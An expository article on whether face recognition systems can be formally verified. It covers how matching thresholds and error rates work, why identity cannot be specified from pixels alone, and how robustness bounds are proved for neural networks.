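# Specifying correctness for face recognition and other learned recognition systems

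## How a face recognition system decides, and what formal verification needs

Face recognition automatically matches people using images of their faces. It unlocks phones, compares travellers with their passport photos, and lets police search stored mugshots for a suspect. About 131 million Americans use it every day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Since the mid-2010s most systems have relied on deep neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using example images.

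Formal verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program meets a written statement of what it should do. The proof covers every input the statement covers, including untested ones. The statement, called a formal specification, has to be exact enough for an algorithm to check. The idea goes back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials was correct, as Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. People who work on face recognition also use the word "verification" for the unrelated task of deciding whether two face images show the same person, more plainly called one-to-one matching.

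To formally verify a face recognition system, someone must first write its specification. Writing it requires some knowledge of what the system computes and what a specification must contain.

### From photograph to decision

Almost every current system processes a photograph in the same few steps. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows a surveillance image through these steps and gives the amount of data left at each stage. The image starts as roughly two million pixel values. A detector, itself a neural network, finds the face and marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then turns, scales and crops the image until the landmarks sit at standard positions. The result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total.

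A second network turns this square into an embedding, a list of typically 512 numbers. The simplest kind of training, which the Federation of American Scientists describes, uses pairs of images. It adjusts the network's parameters to make the two embeddings more alike if the images show the same person and less alike if they show different people. The trained network can also distinguish people who were not in the training images, so an operator can enrol a new traveller from a photo without retraining.

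To compare two embeddings *x* and *y*, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. With two numbers instead of 512, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

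The last step compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches it, the system declares a match. The operator picks the threshold, and operators pick very differently, even with embeddings from the same family of networks, called ArcFace. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system, uses 0.35, a value its developers reached by experiment. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), on recognising faces from the side, uses 0.5. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, and its developers settled on 0.72 after trying 200 labelled pairs. A pair that scores 0.6 would count as a match under the first two settings and as two strangers under the third. (The networks and cameras differ, so the three scales are not strictly comparable.)

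### One pair, or a whole gallery

In one-to-one matching, as at a border gate, the system takes two images and answers yes or no. In one-to-many search, it takes one image, the probe, and compares it with a stored collection, the gallery, which might hold mugshots or driving-licence photos. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the similarity between the probe and every gallery image, then rank the gallery by score.

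How the ranking is used depends on the application. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that runs large public tests of face recognition, distinguishes "lights out" identification from investigation. In lights-out identification, no person looks at the result, so the system needs a threshold above zero and returns only the candidates that clear it. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and a human reviews the ranked list. Grother's sample list has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016 (not every algorithm reports cosines, which can't exceed 1). An investigator may look at all eight. A threshold of 3.0 would return only the first and exclude the second, which scored 2.998.

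### Counting the errors

One-to-one matching can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs, images of two different people, that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs, two images of one person, that it wrongly rejects. Here are ten pairs with invented scores, judged at two thresholds:

| Pair | Images show | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
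|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same person | 0.81 | match | match |
| 2 | same person | 0.74 | match | match |
| 3 | same person | 0.66 | match | match |
| 4 | same person | 0.52 | match | no match (error) |
| 5 | same person | 0.38 | no match (error) | no match (error) |
| 6 | different people | 0.55 | match (error) | no match |
| 7 | different people | 0.41 | match (error) | no match |
| 8 | different people | 0.29 | no match | no match |
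| 9 | different people | 0.17 | no match | no match |
| 10 | different people | 0.06 | no match | no match |

At a threshold of 0.40, the system accepts two of the five impostor pairs and rejects one of the five genuine pairs, so the FMR is 40% and the FNMR is 20%. At 0.60, the FMR drops to zero and the FNMR doubles to 40%. No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because pair 6 scores higher than pairs 4 and 5. At 0.50, the system makes one error of each kind, so both rates are 20%. Engineers call this the equal-error point, and *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* sets its threshold by finding this point on a separate set of images. Working systems make far fewer errors than the one in this table, but they face the same trade-off. Raising the threshold drives the FMR towards zero and the FNMR towards one (NIST, 2019).

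One-to-many search has its own pair of error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. Both rates depend on the threshold T and the number of people enrolled N, and FNIR also depends on R, the number of candidates that somebody examines. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore writes them as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T).

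The size of the gallery matters a great deal. Suppose every comparison between strangers has the same chance of a false match, independently of the others. A search against *n* strangers then comes back clean with probability (1 − FMR)ⁿ, and so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ

which is close to *n* × FMR as long as that product is small. For one of its 2019 experiments NIST took a threshold that had given an FMR of 0.00003 on mugshots, three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. At that rate a search against 1,000 people would go wrong about 3% of the time, and a search against 100,000 people about 95% of the time. NIST (2022) gives a fuller version of the formula, with separate rates for different groups of people, and points to one algorithm that behaves as the formula predicts and another that does not. Where it does hold, a large gallery needs a much higher threshold than a phone, and the price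 is a higher FNIR.

### System, environment, property

All four rates come from counting errors in a finite set of trials. A formal proof needs different information. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) describes a typical verification procedure as taking three things: the system, a model of its environment (whatever supplies its inputs), and a property the system must satisfy in that environment. The procedure produces a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, a specific case in which it fails, though in practice it may run out of time first.

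For a program that turns one input *x* into one output *y*, the property usually takes this form:

for every x and y: if P(x), then Q(x, y)

The precondition, P, defines which inputs count, and so serves as the environment model. The postcondition, Q, defines what must be true of the output. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the program adds 1 to its input x, P is "x is at most 0.1", and Q is "the result is at most 1". The property is false, with x = 0.1 as a counterexample, because the result is 1.1. Tightening P to "x is at most 0" makes the property true.

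Sorting a list of numbers is about as good as it gets for this method. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes the specification in logical symbols, but it also fits on one line of near-English:

if the output on (x₁, …, xₘ) is (y₁, …, yₘ), then y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ, and the y's are the x's in some order

There is no precondition because the input can be any list of numbers. Q needs both halves. A program that always returned (0, 0, 0) would satisfy the first half, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second. Together they allow exactly one output for each list, so (3, 1, 2) must become (1, 2, 3). The line is therefore a complete specification, and it applies equally to a routine written by a programmer and a network trained to sort. Bollig also shows that, given enough time, an algorithm can always decide whether a network meets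 such a specification if the network is built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a harder and heavily studied case. Its designers had a table of more than two gigabytes that listed the advisory for each situation. To save memory, they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that these simulations could not rule out faulty behaviour in the networks, since their inputs vary continuously, and set out to prove properties of the networks.

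Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder in feet, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The network scores each of five possible advisories, which are clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

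One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested says, informally, that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Its formal version reads:

- P: the distance is between 250 and 400 feet; the intruder lies 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left of straight ahead (about 11 to 23 degrees); its heading is within 0.005 radians of directly opposite; the aircraft's own speed is between 100 and 400 feet per second, and the intruder's between 0 and 400.
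- Q: "strong right" has the lowest score.

"Near" and "from the left" have become ranges of numbers that instruments can report.

The checking algorithm, Reluplex, searches for an input that satisfies P and breaks Q. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU is either passing its number on or blocking it, so a naive search might face 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can. On this property it never needed more than 46 nested splits, and after a little over five hours it had established that no violating input exists. (The implementation used rounded arithmetic, with checks on the accumulated error, so strictly speaking a small gap remained.)

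Other properties failed. One required a particular network, at a large vertical separation and after a "weak left" advisory, either to repeat "weak left" or to give the all-clear. Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Another property required that the all-clear never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. When a verifier finds a counterexample, people still have to decide whether to change the system or the property.

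The same properties are now a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 combinations of network and property. The competition allows 116 seconds for each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Unlike the line about sorting, the ten properties are not a full specification. Albarghouthi points out that they leave many scenarios uncovered, and that choosing them requires someone who knows collision avoidance.

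### The same form, for faces

Now take one-to-one matching, and start from two aligned images *a* and *b*, each an array of 12,544 pixels. The system is easy to write down. If *f* is the embedding network and *t* the threshold, it outputs "match" when the cosine similarity of f(a) and f(b) is at least *t*, and all of that is arithmetic. The precondition can fix the size of the arrays and the range of the pixel values. The postcondition has to say when "match" is the right output, as a condition on *a* and *b*:

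for every a and b satisfying P: the system outputs "match" if and only if ____________

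## Why no formula says that two images show the same person

A verifier can't check the natural specification, "*a* and *b* show the same person", because it has only the pixel values of the two images and needs a condition on those numbers. Whether the images show the same person depends on who was in front of the camera when each was taken. When people dispute that, they turn to fingerprints, documents and witnesses, none of which are in the image files.

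Specialists in formal verification have held for a decade, with varying degrees of caution, that nobody can write a formula of this kind. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) wrote that a learned component is difficult to specify, and "perhaps even impossible" when its task is a kind of Turing test, judged against human performance. Seshia and colleagues later called it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify any task that mimics human perception, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for testing systems with such components, uses nearly the same wording. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, conclude more bluntly that it is impossible to specify formally, without appealing to statistics, that a network classifies pedestrians correctly.

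None of these works proves the claim. Each states it briefly, then describes a workaround. Some of the reasons for the claim are much stronger than others, so they are worth setting out.

### Both halves of the specification

Even the precondition, P, is a problem, because it should limit the claim to photographs of faces. If each pixel can take 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰²⁰⁹ possible images of 112 by 112 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. If P admits them all, the postcondition has to define the correct output for static, and the verifier will keep returning static as a counterexample. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect the same problem with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A deliberately broad model of the traffic would produce too many spurious bug reports.

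If P admits only photographs of faces, someone has to define "photograph of a face" in terms of pixels, which is another recognition task. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes a "capture envelope" within which systems should work. It limits the head's position (within 8 degrees of upright and 5 degrees of facing the camera), lighting, expression, blur and several other conditions. But the angle of a head is defined by how the head and camera are oriented, not by pixel values. Software can estimate it from the pixels, usually with another trained network, which also needs a specification.

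The usual argument that we have no formula for the postcondition is that such a formula would make the network pointless. Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that people use machine learning because they can't state clear requirements.

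Even when a task can be specified exactly, people may still need to write a program or train a network to do it. A specification of sorting, for example, doesn't provide a sorting program. ACAS Xu's designers wanted networks even though they already had a complete table of advisories. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of factoring. The condition A × B = C makes it easy to check two proposed factors of 5,332,114 but doesn't help to find them.

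Face matching differs from factoring because its output is a single yes or no. If someone had a complete formula for whether images *a* and *b* show the same person, and a computer could evaluate it quickly, that formula would be a perfect recogniser, with no search left to do.

Given equations for faces and cameras, the formula "there is a face which, under some pair of lightings and camera positions, produces both *a* and *b*" would define exactly whether images *a* and *b* *could* show one face. It would be far too slow to evaluate, but a network could serve as a fast approximation to it. However, it would not define whether the images show the same person, because two strangers who look enough alike would satisfy it.

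### Candidate definitions

The simplest candidate specification is a list of labelled photographs. "Match" is the correct output for a pair if the list assigns both images to the same person. This definition is exact, and checking a system against it means running the system on every pair in the list, as in ordinary testing. But the list doesn't cover photographs taken after it was made. Serrano and colleagues note that a finite set of images necessarily gives an incomplete picture.

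The labels can be wrong, too. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) used photographs from festivals for twins and reports that some people had received a new identifier in a later year, so some apparent false matches were correct. Other records listed person A as the twin of B, and B as the twin of C. Grother lists the same kind of labelling error as one cause of high-scoring "impostor" pairs among 12 million mugshots. When the labels and the algorithm disagree, someone has to find out who was in the picture, which would make no sense if the labels defined the correct answer.

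Pixel distance is the next candidate: two images show the same person if the average squared difference between their pixels is small. Take three invented images of four pixels each:

| Image | Pixel values | Average squared difference from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100, 120, 140, 160 | 0 |
| Ann, with a lamp on | 160, 180, 200, 220 | 3,600 |
| Beth, in the first light | 110, 115, 150, 150 | 81.25 |

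Any cut-off that accepts the second picture of Ann also accepts Beth. Hu and colleagues reject this measure because it poorly reflects how much change a person sees. They instead use scores designed to predict perceived image quality. Those scores are suited to measuring how much frost or blur has degraded a given picture, but they don't help compare two photographs of someone taken ten years apart.

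A third idea, older than neural networks, is to measure the face, for example by dividing the distance between the eyes by the distance from eyes to mouth. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the image, but it does depend on the pose. If the head turns 40 degrees to the side, the distance between the eyes shrinks by roughly a quarter in the image, while the vertical distance hardly changes. Correcting for that requires knowing the angle, and even taking the measurement requires a definition of "corner of the mouth" in pixels. Current systems use a trained detector to find these points.

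A person's face also changes over time. Grother reports a test in which an algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for travellers whose stored photographs were ten years old. Among those whose stored photographs showed them as young teenagers, it failed to find 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Any fixed measurement has to allow for that much change in one person and still distinguish two people who look alike.

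### Identical twins

Nobody has found a formula, and the case of twins supports the stronger conclusion that no formula using only the pixels can always be right. Suppose Ann and Beth are identical twins, *a* is a photograph of Ann, and *b* is an array of pixels that either sister's face could have produced. The right answer is "match" if Ann sat for *b* and "no match" if Beth did. The system receives the same numbers in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is wrong in one of them.

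If such a *b* exists, then the claim "for every pair of photographs, the system outputs 'match' exactly when they show the same person" is false for every system that sees only the images, however the system works, so no proof technique could establish it.

Does such a *b* exist? Hanaoka and colleagues, at NIST, ran the algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between mugshots of different people of the same sex would produce a false match. At these thresholds, five of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched 99.5% to 99.6% of identical-twin pairs, 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs, and 3% to 16% of different-sex fraternal pairs.

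The five algorithms separated only a few pairs of identical twins, and those pairs had visible differences, such as face shape or a hat. Raising the threshold would have rejected too many genuine pairs for the algorithms to be useful. A handful of other algorithms rarely confused twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same twin. Algorithms had improved for years on mugshots without improving on twins of the same sex.

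These results are about algorithms, but the argument depends on a fact about images. Hanaoka and colleagues think the images may contain more information than the algorithms use. They point to a method patented in 2004 that told twins apart by skin texture, for which 120 pixels between the eyes was enough. The median distance in the festival portraits is about 805 pixels. Many networks shrink their input before processing it, and a square 112 pixels wide can't hold two eyes 120 pixels apart. Grother adds that people may do better than algorithms on twins if the image is good enough.

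It is an open question whether twins could produce the same array in a sharp portrait. This is much easier to believe for the immigration photographs in the same study, which have a median of 42 pixels between the eyes. At low enough quality, even people who aren't twins could produce the same array, since an entirely black frame could be a picture of anyone.

A precondition could require sharp images, but it couldn't exclude twins, because "neither person has an identical twin" is also a condition on people, not images. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin.

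The better reply is to settle for a weaker definition, based on probability. In any given population of photographs, each pair (*a*, *b*) has some probability of showing one person. A system could answer "match" whenever that probability exceeds a chosen level, and no function of the pixels could do better for a given balance between false matches and missed matches. This definition is precise, and it still applies to twins. But it depends on the distribution of all the face photographs the system will receive, which nobody can write down. People can only draw samples from that distribution and count errors, which is the kind of statistical definition that Serrano and colleagues set aside.

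### What can be stated exactly

Many narrower properties of face matching can be stated exactly. Seshia and colleagues sort the properties proposed for neural networks into eleven classes, with examples from driving, loan applications and sorting. The last column of the table applies these classes to one-to-one face matching.

| Class | What it requires | For faces |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole system meets its goal, e.g. a car keeps its distance | Partly. "The gate opens only after a match" is exact, but "only for the passport's owner" brings identity back |
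| Robustness | Small changes to the input leave the output alone | Yes |
| Input-output relation | If P holds of the input, Q holds of the output | Only fragments, since the full version is the blank |
| Semantic invariance | All inputs in the same group get the same output | Yes for shifted or rescaled copies of an image, no for "all photographs of Ann" |
| Monotonicity | The output follows an ordering of the inputs | Barely. Images have no natural order, though a higher threshold must never create a match |
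| Fairness | Similar people, or whole groups, get similar treatment | The formulas yes, but sex or region of birth must come from records outside the image |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs come from the same distribution as the training data | As an assumption only |
| Coverage | The tests exercise a stated set of conditions | Yes |
| Temporal | Behaviour over time follows stated rules | For video, e.g. a tracked face must not change identity between frames |
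| Learning algorithm | The training software does what it should | Yes, but this constrains the software and not the resulting network |
| Semantic robustness | Similar scenes, once rendered as images, get similar outputs | Yes, relative to the rendering software |

Semantic invariance is the closest property to the missing specification. Its general form divides all inputs into groups and requires one output per group. If someone could group all face images by person, this form would give most of the specification, namely that embeddings are the same within a group and clearly different across groups. The requirement can therefore be written in logic, but the grouping it needs is missing. If twins can produce the same pixel array, no such grouping exists, because one image would belong to two people.

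Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, are hopeful about such fragments. They agree that correct vision is difficult to characterise in general, but think that engineers who know what a vision system is for can begin to state rules it must satisfy. They suggest object permanence, physical plausibility and invariance to certain changes in rotation and lighting.

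Identity itself supplies three rules of this sort:

- every image matches itself;
- if *a* matches *b*, then *b* matches *a*;
- if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*.

A system that thresholds cosine similarity always satisfies the first two rules, because the cosine of an embedding with itself is 1 and the order of the two embeddings makes no difference. But it can break the third. Suppose the embeddings of images *a*, *b* and *c* lie in one plane, at angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring images score cos 40° = 0.77, and the outer two score cos 80° = 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, but *a* doesn't match *c*. If each image shows one person, at least one of those three verdicts is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing who the people are.

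A threshold system that obeyed the third rule for every possible image would have to judge everyone to be the same person. Any two aligned face images can be joined by a sequence of images that gradually blends one into the other. The embedding network is a continuous function (treating pixel values as continuous, and assuming the embedding never becomes all zeros), so if the steps are small enough, each image matches the next. By the third rule, the first image must then match the last.

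People do make images that blend faces. Grother shows a morph of George W. Bush and Barack Obama that resembles both, and "which person is this?" has no right answer for such an image. Excluding morphs from the precondition would require defining them, which raises the same difficulty again.

### Proofs, models and the world

The gap between pixels and people is an extreme case of a problem that critics raised about all program proofs in the 1980s. Smith begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. He sees no reason to believe that a proof of the software's correctness would have prevented the alarm.

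Smith argues that designers build a computer system around a simplified model of the world and write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. A proof then shows that the program and specification agree, which Smith would call "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world, for which Smith says there is no theory. That relation failed when a US missile-warning system mistook the rising moon for an attack.

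Even a program that meets its specification can be of little use. A factoring program specified by A × B = C may return 1 and 14 when given 14. If its author then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, took a stricter view. People can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. Running programs are causal processes in physical machines, so a completely reliable guarantee about them is "not even a theoretical possibility". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, lists some things programmers take for granted, such as a working compiler and hardware that doesn't overheat. Paulson thinks every such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily formal verification. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted on having always accepted program verification as a branch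 of applied mathematics, so the disagreement is smaller than the 1988 wording suggests.

*Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) is the most detailed reply to Smith. Ladkin denies that abstraction always distorts. A scale model of an aircraft is a separate object that shares some of the aircraft's properties, whereas the number five, applied to a bowl of five oranges, is true of the bowl itself. When a requirement concerns features like the number of oranges, a proof can give exact knowledge about the world. The question is then which kinds of system can have such a proof.

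Ladkin concedes that nobody can verify requirements in the way one verifies code. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) answers Fetzer's claim that verifying real programs is impossible by pointing out that if the specification is a statement that is always true, a one-step proof covers any real program. This refutes the claim, but only with a guarantee that has no practical value. The equivalent for face matching would be "the system outputs either 'match' or 'no match'".

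Ladkin's question is useful here because face matching differs from the ACAS Xu proofs in how the model relates to the world. In those proofs, the model contains a distance in feet, and an instrument measures the corresponding distance in the sky. Engineers can test the instrument separately and leave the rest to the proof. A model made of pixel arrays contains no people. The pixel values are true of the image file in the way that five is true of the oranges, but whose face the image shows is not a property of the file. The entire task in face matching is to establish what Smith calls the unexplained relation between model and world.

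### Putting people into the model

One response is to build a model that includes people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Seshia and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees for AI systems on three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the model's terms; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

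Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal isn't about faces, but it offers a way to state the missing condition. In a world model with individual people and cameras that turn them into images, it is easy to write the condition that both images came from the same individual. Serrano and colleagues do something similar on a small scale, with a network that generates pictures of a road. Twins are still a problem, since in an accurate model the verifier might well find that every system limited to pixels sometimes errs. Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilistic guarantees, so a bound on the error rate would still count.

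Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) challenges the world model. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need both a highly accurate model and accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson doubts that anyone will have these for the complicated physical, biological and social settings where AI poses its most serious risks. This is Smith's objection applied to a more ambitious goal.

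Existing work on vehicles partly supports both sides, and the assumptions in its proofs support Dickson. Fulton and colleagues describe a typical proof that a car will stop before a stop sign. The proof treats the sign's position as known, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image, so the proof does not cover perception. It also assumes that the equations of motion are accurate, and proofs about traffic assume that the designer knows what other road users might do.

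But Fulton and colleagues also warn against relying on statistics alone, because driving enough miles to demonstrate safety is unrealistic and every small modification would mean starting again. They propose that the system keep checking its modelling assumptions while it runs. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry similarly proposed looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the guarantee and that the system can monitor efficiently. The guarantee then depends on those assumptions, and the system raises an alarm if one fails. Where engineers can find such assumptions, this is a good answer to Dickson.

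In face matching, software can check only some of the conditions that a claim of identity depends on. At a border gate, it can estimate the traveller's head angle, the lighting and the resolution, and refuse to decide when they are poor. It can't determine from a photograph whether the traveller has a twin, or whether the world model's account of how faces vary and age holds for this face. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the full claim of identity. The advocates' case is stronger for narrower claims whose conditions a machine can check.

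## Proving that small image changes do not alter the decision

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property in that table. A decision is locally robust if it stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the interest to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels could change the decisions of even the most accurate networks. In face recognition, such a change might cause a border gate to admit a stranger or reject the passport's owner.

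A classifier gives each possible class a score and reports the class with the highest one. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it as robust at an image *x*, with radius ε, if:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then x′ gets the same class as x

The double bars stand for a distance between images. One common choice, L∞, is the largest change to any pixel value. Another, L2, is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel of a 112 by 112 image changes by two grey levels out of 255, the L∞ distance is 0.008 and the L2 distance is 0.88.

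This specification only compares the network's answers with each other, not with what the picture shows, so nobody has to define identity to write it.

### How much room a match has

For one-to-one matching, the simplest version keeps one image, *a*, fixed and lets the other vary:

for every b′: if ‖b′ − b‖ ≤ ε, then (a, b′) gets the same verdict as (a, b)

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) studies perceptual hashes, short codes that help websites recognise copies of known pictures. It assumes that the attacker can alter the submitted picture but not the registered one. The same assumption holds at a border gate if the passport photo is genuine.

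The margin is easy to calculate once every embedding has length 1. Two such embeddings with cosine similarity S are √(2 − 2S) apart. A pair that scores 0.6 is therefore √0.8 = 0.894 apart, and a threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a distance of √1.2 = 1.095. Moving one embedding by some amount can't increase the distance between the two by more than that amount. So any change to the photograph that moves its embedding by less than 1.095 − 0.894 = 0.201 leaves the match standing. (This is slightly cautious. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, and the shortest move that breaks this match is actually 0.231.)

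If both photographs can change, the two movements must total less than 0.201. For a pair that barely matches, with a score of 0.45, the limit is only 0.047.

The hard part is finding how far a given change in the pixels can move the embedding. *Envisage* (2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, measured this for ArcFace. In each of 51 cases, it added random noise at five strengths to part of the picture and divided the shift in the embedding by the size of the noise. It then used the 95th percentile of these 255 ratios as an upper bound. A proof needs a bound on the worst possible change, and this percentile doesn't provide one, because one ratio in twenty lies above it and an attacker wouldn't pick a change at random.

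### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input, *x*, which says how far a pixel has moved from its original value, on a scale where the permitted range is −1 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

The score is *s* = 0.6 − h₁ + h₂, and the system declares a match if *s* is positive. The original picture has *x* = 0 and scores 0.6. To prove that the decision does not change, we must show that *s* is positive for every permitted *x*.

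Interval propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, 2x − 1 is between −3 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ are both between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4 and at most 0.6 − 0 + 1 = 1.6. The range includes negative numbers, so it does not settle whether the decision can change.

In fact the score never reaches −0.4. That would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 together, but h₁ is 1 only when x = 1, and then h₂ is also 1. The intervals do not capture the dependence of both neurons on the same pixel.

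Linear bounds keep track of it by replacing each ReLU with a straight line in *x*. Over the permitted range, h₁ never rises above (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends. And h₂ never falls below (2x − 1)/4, because a ReLU's output is always at least a quarter of its input. Substituting both gives

s ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + (2x − 1)/4 = −0.15

The *x* terms cancel, which leaves a bound that is better than −0.4 but still negative. Any fraction from 0 to 1 would have given a valid line for h₂, and a quarter gives the best bound.

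Branch and bound now splits the problem at the point where a ReLU switches on:

- If *x* is negative, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.6.
- If *x* is zero or more, h₁ is exactly *x*. Using a half instead of a quarter for h₂ gives s ≥ 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1.

The score is positive in both cases, so no permitted change undoes the match. The bound of 0.1 is exact because the network outputs 0.1 at x = 0.5.

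*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, takes the same steps on large networks. The verifier tunes the fractions automatically and computes bounds for thousands of split cases at once on a graphics processor. The paper's experiments also show how fast intervals deteriorate with depth. Using intervals instead of linear bounds for some inner neurons shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

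Splitting also takes a lot of time and memory. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, memory is often the tighter limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's parameters over two processors and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on some wide networks, but found that the adjustable fractions used most of the memory during splitting.

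### Two copies of one network

If the stored photograph is fixed, its embedding is just a list of constants, and the verifier has to analyse only the network's response to the other image. If both images can vary, the property involves two runs of the same network. Global robustness is of this type. Applied to an embedding network *f*, it requires that:

for every b and b′: if ‖b′ − b‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(b′) − f(b)‖ ≤ δ

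With δ = 0.2 and embeddings of length 1, the proof would guarantee that small image changes do not alter the decision for any pair that scores 0.6 or more against a threshold of 0.4. This includes pairs photographed after the proof was completed.

Verifiers handle such properties by making a copy of the network for each run. Analysing the copies separately loses the relation between their inputs. Suppose a pixel can have any value from 0 to 1, and its altered value must be within 0.1 of the original. Separate ranges allow a difference from −1 to 1, although the true range is −0.1 to 0.1. Fukuda and colleagues therefore calculate bounds on the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies, and split cases by the sign of that difference. On 817 problems involving aircraft, digits, small photographs and traffic signs, their method solved more of them than methods that split cases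 by individual neurons. It is approximate, so it can fail to prove a true property.

Even writing such a property down used to be awkward. VNN-LIB, the standard language for these problems, assumed in its first version a single network with a single input and output. Users got around this by merging several networks into one file. According to Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the merging stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between copies, and it meant that the file they checked wasn't the one in use. Version 2.0 lets the user declare a second copy directly. For face matching, the declarations might read:

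```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,112,112])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,512]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,112,112])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,512]))
```

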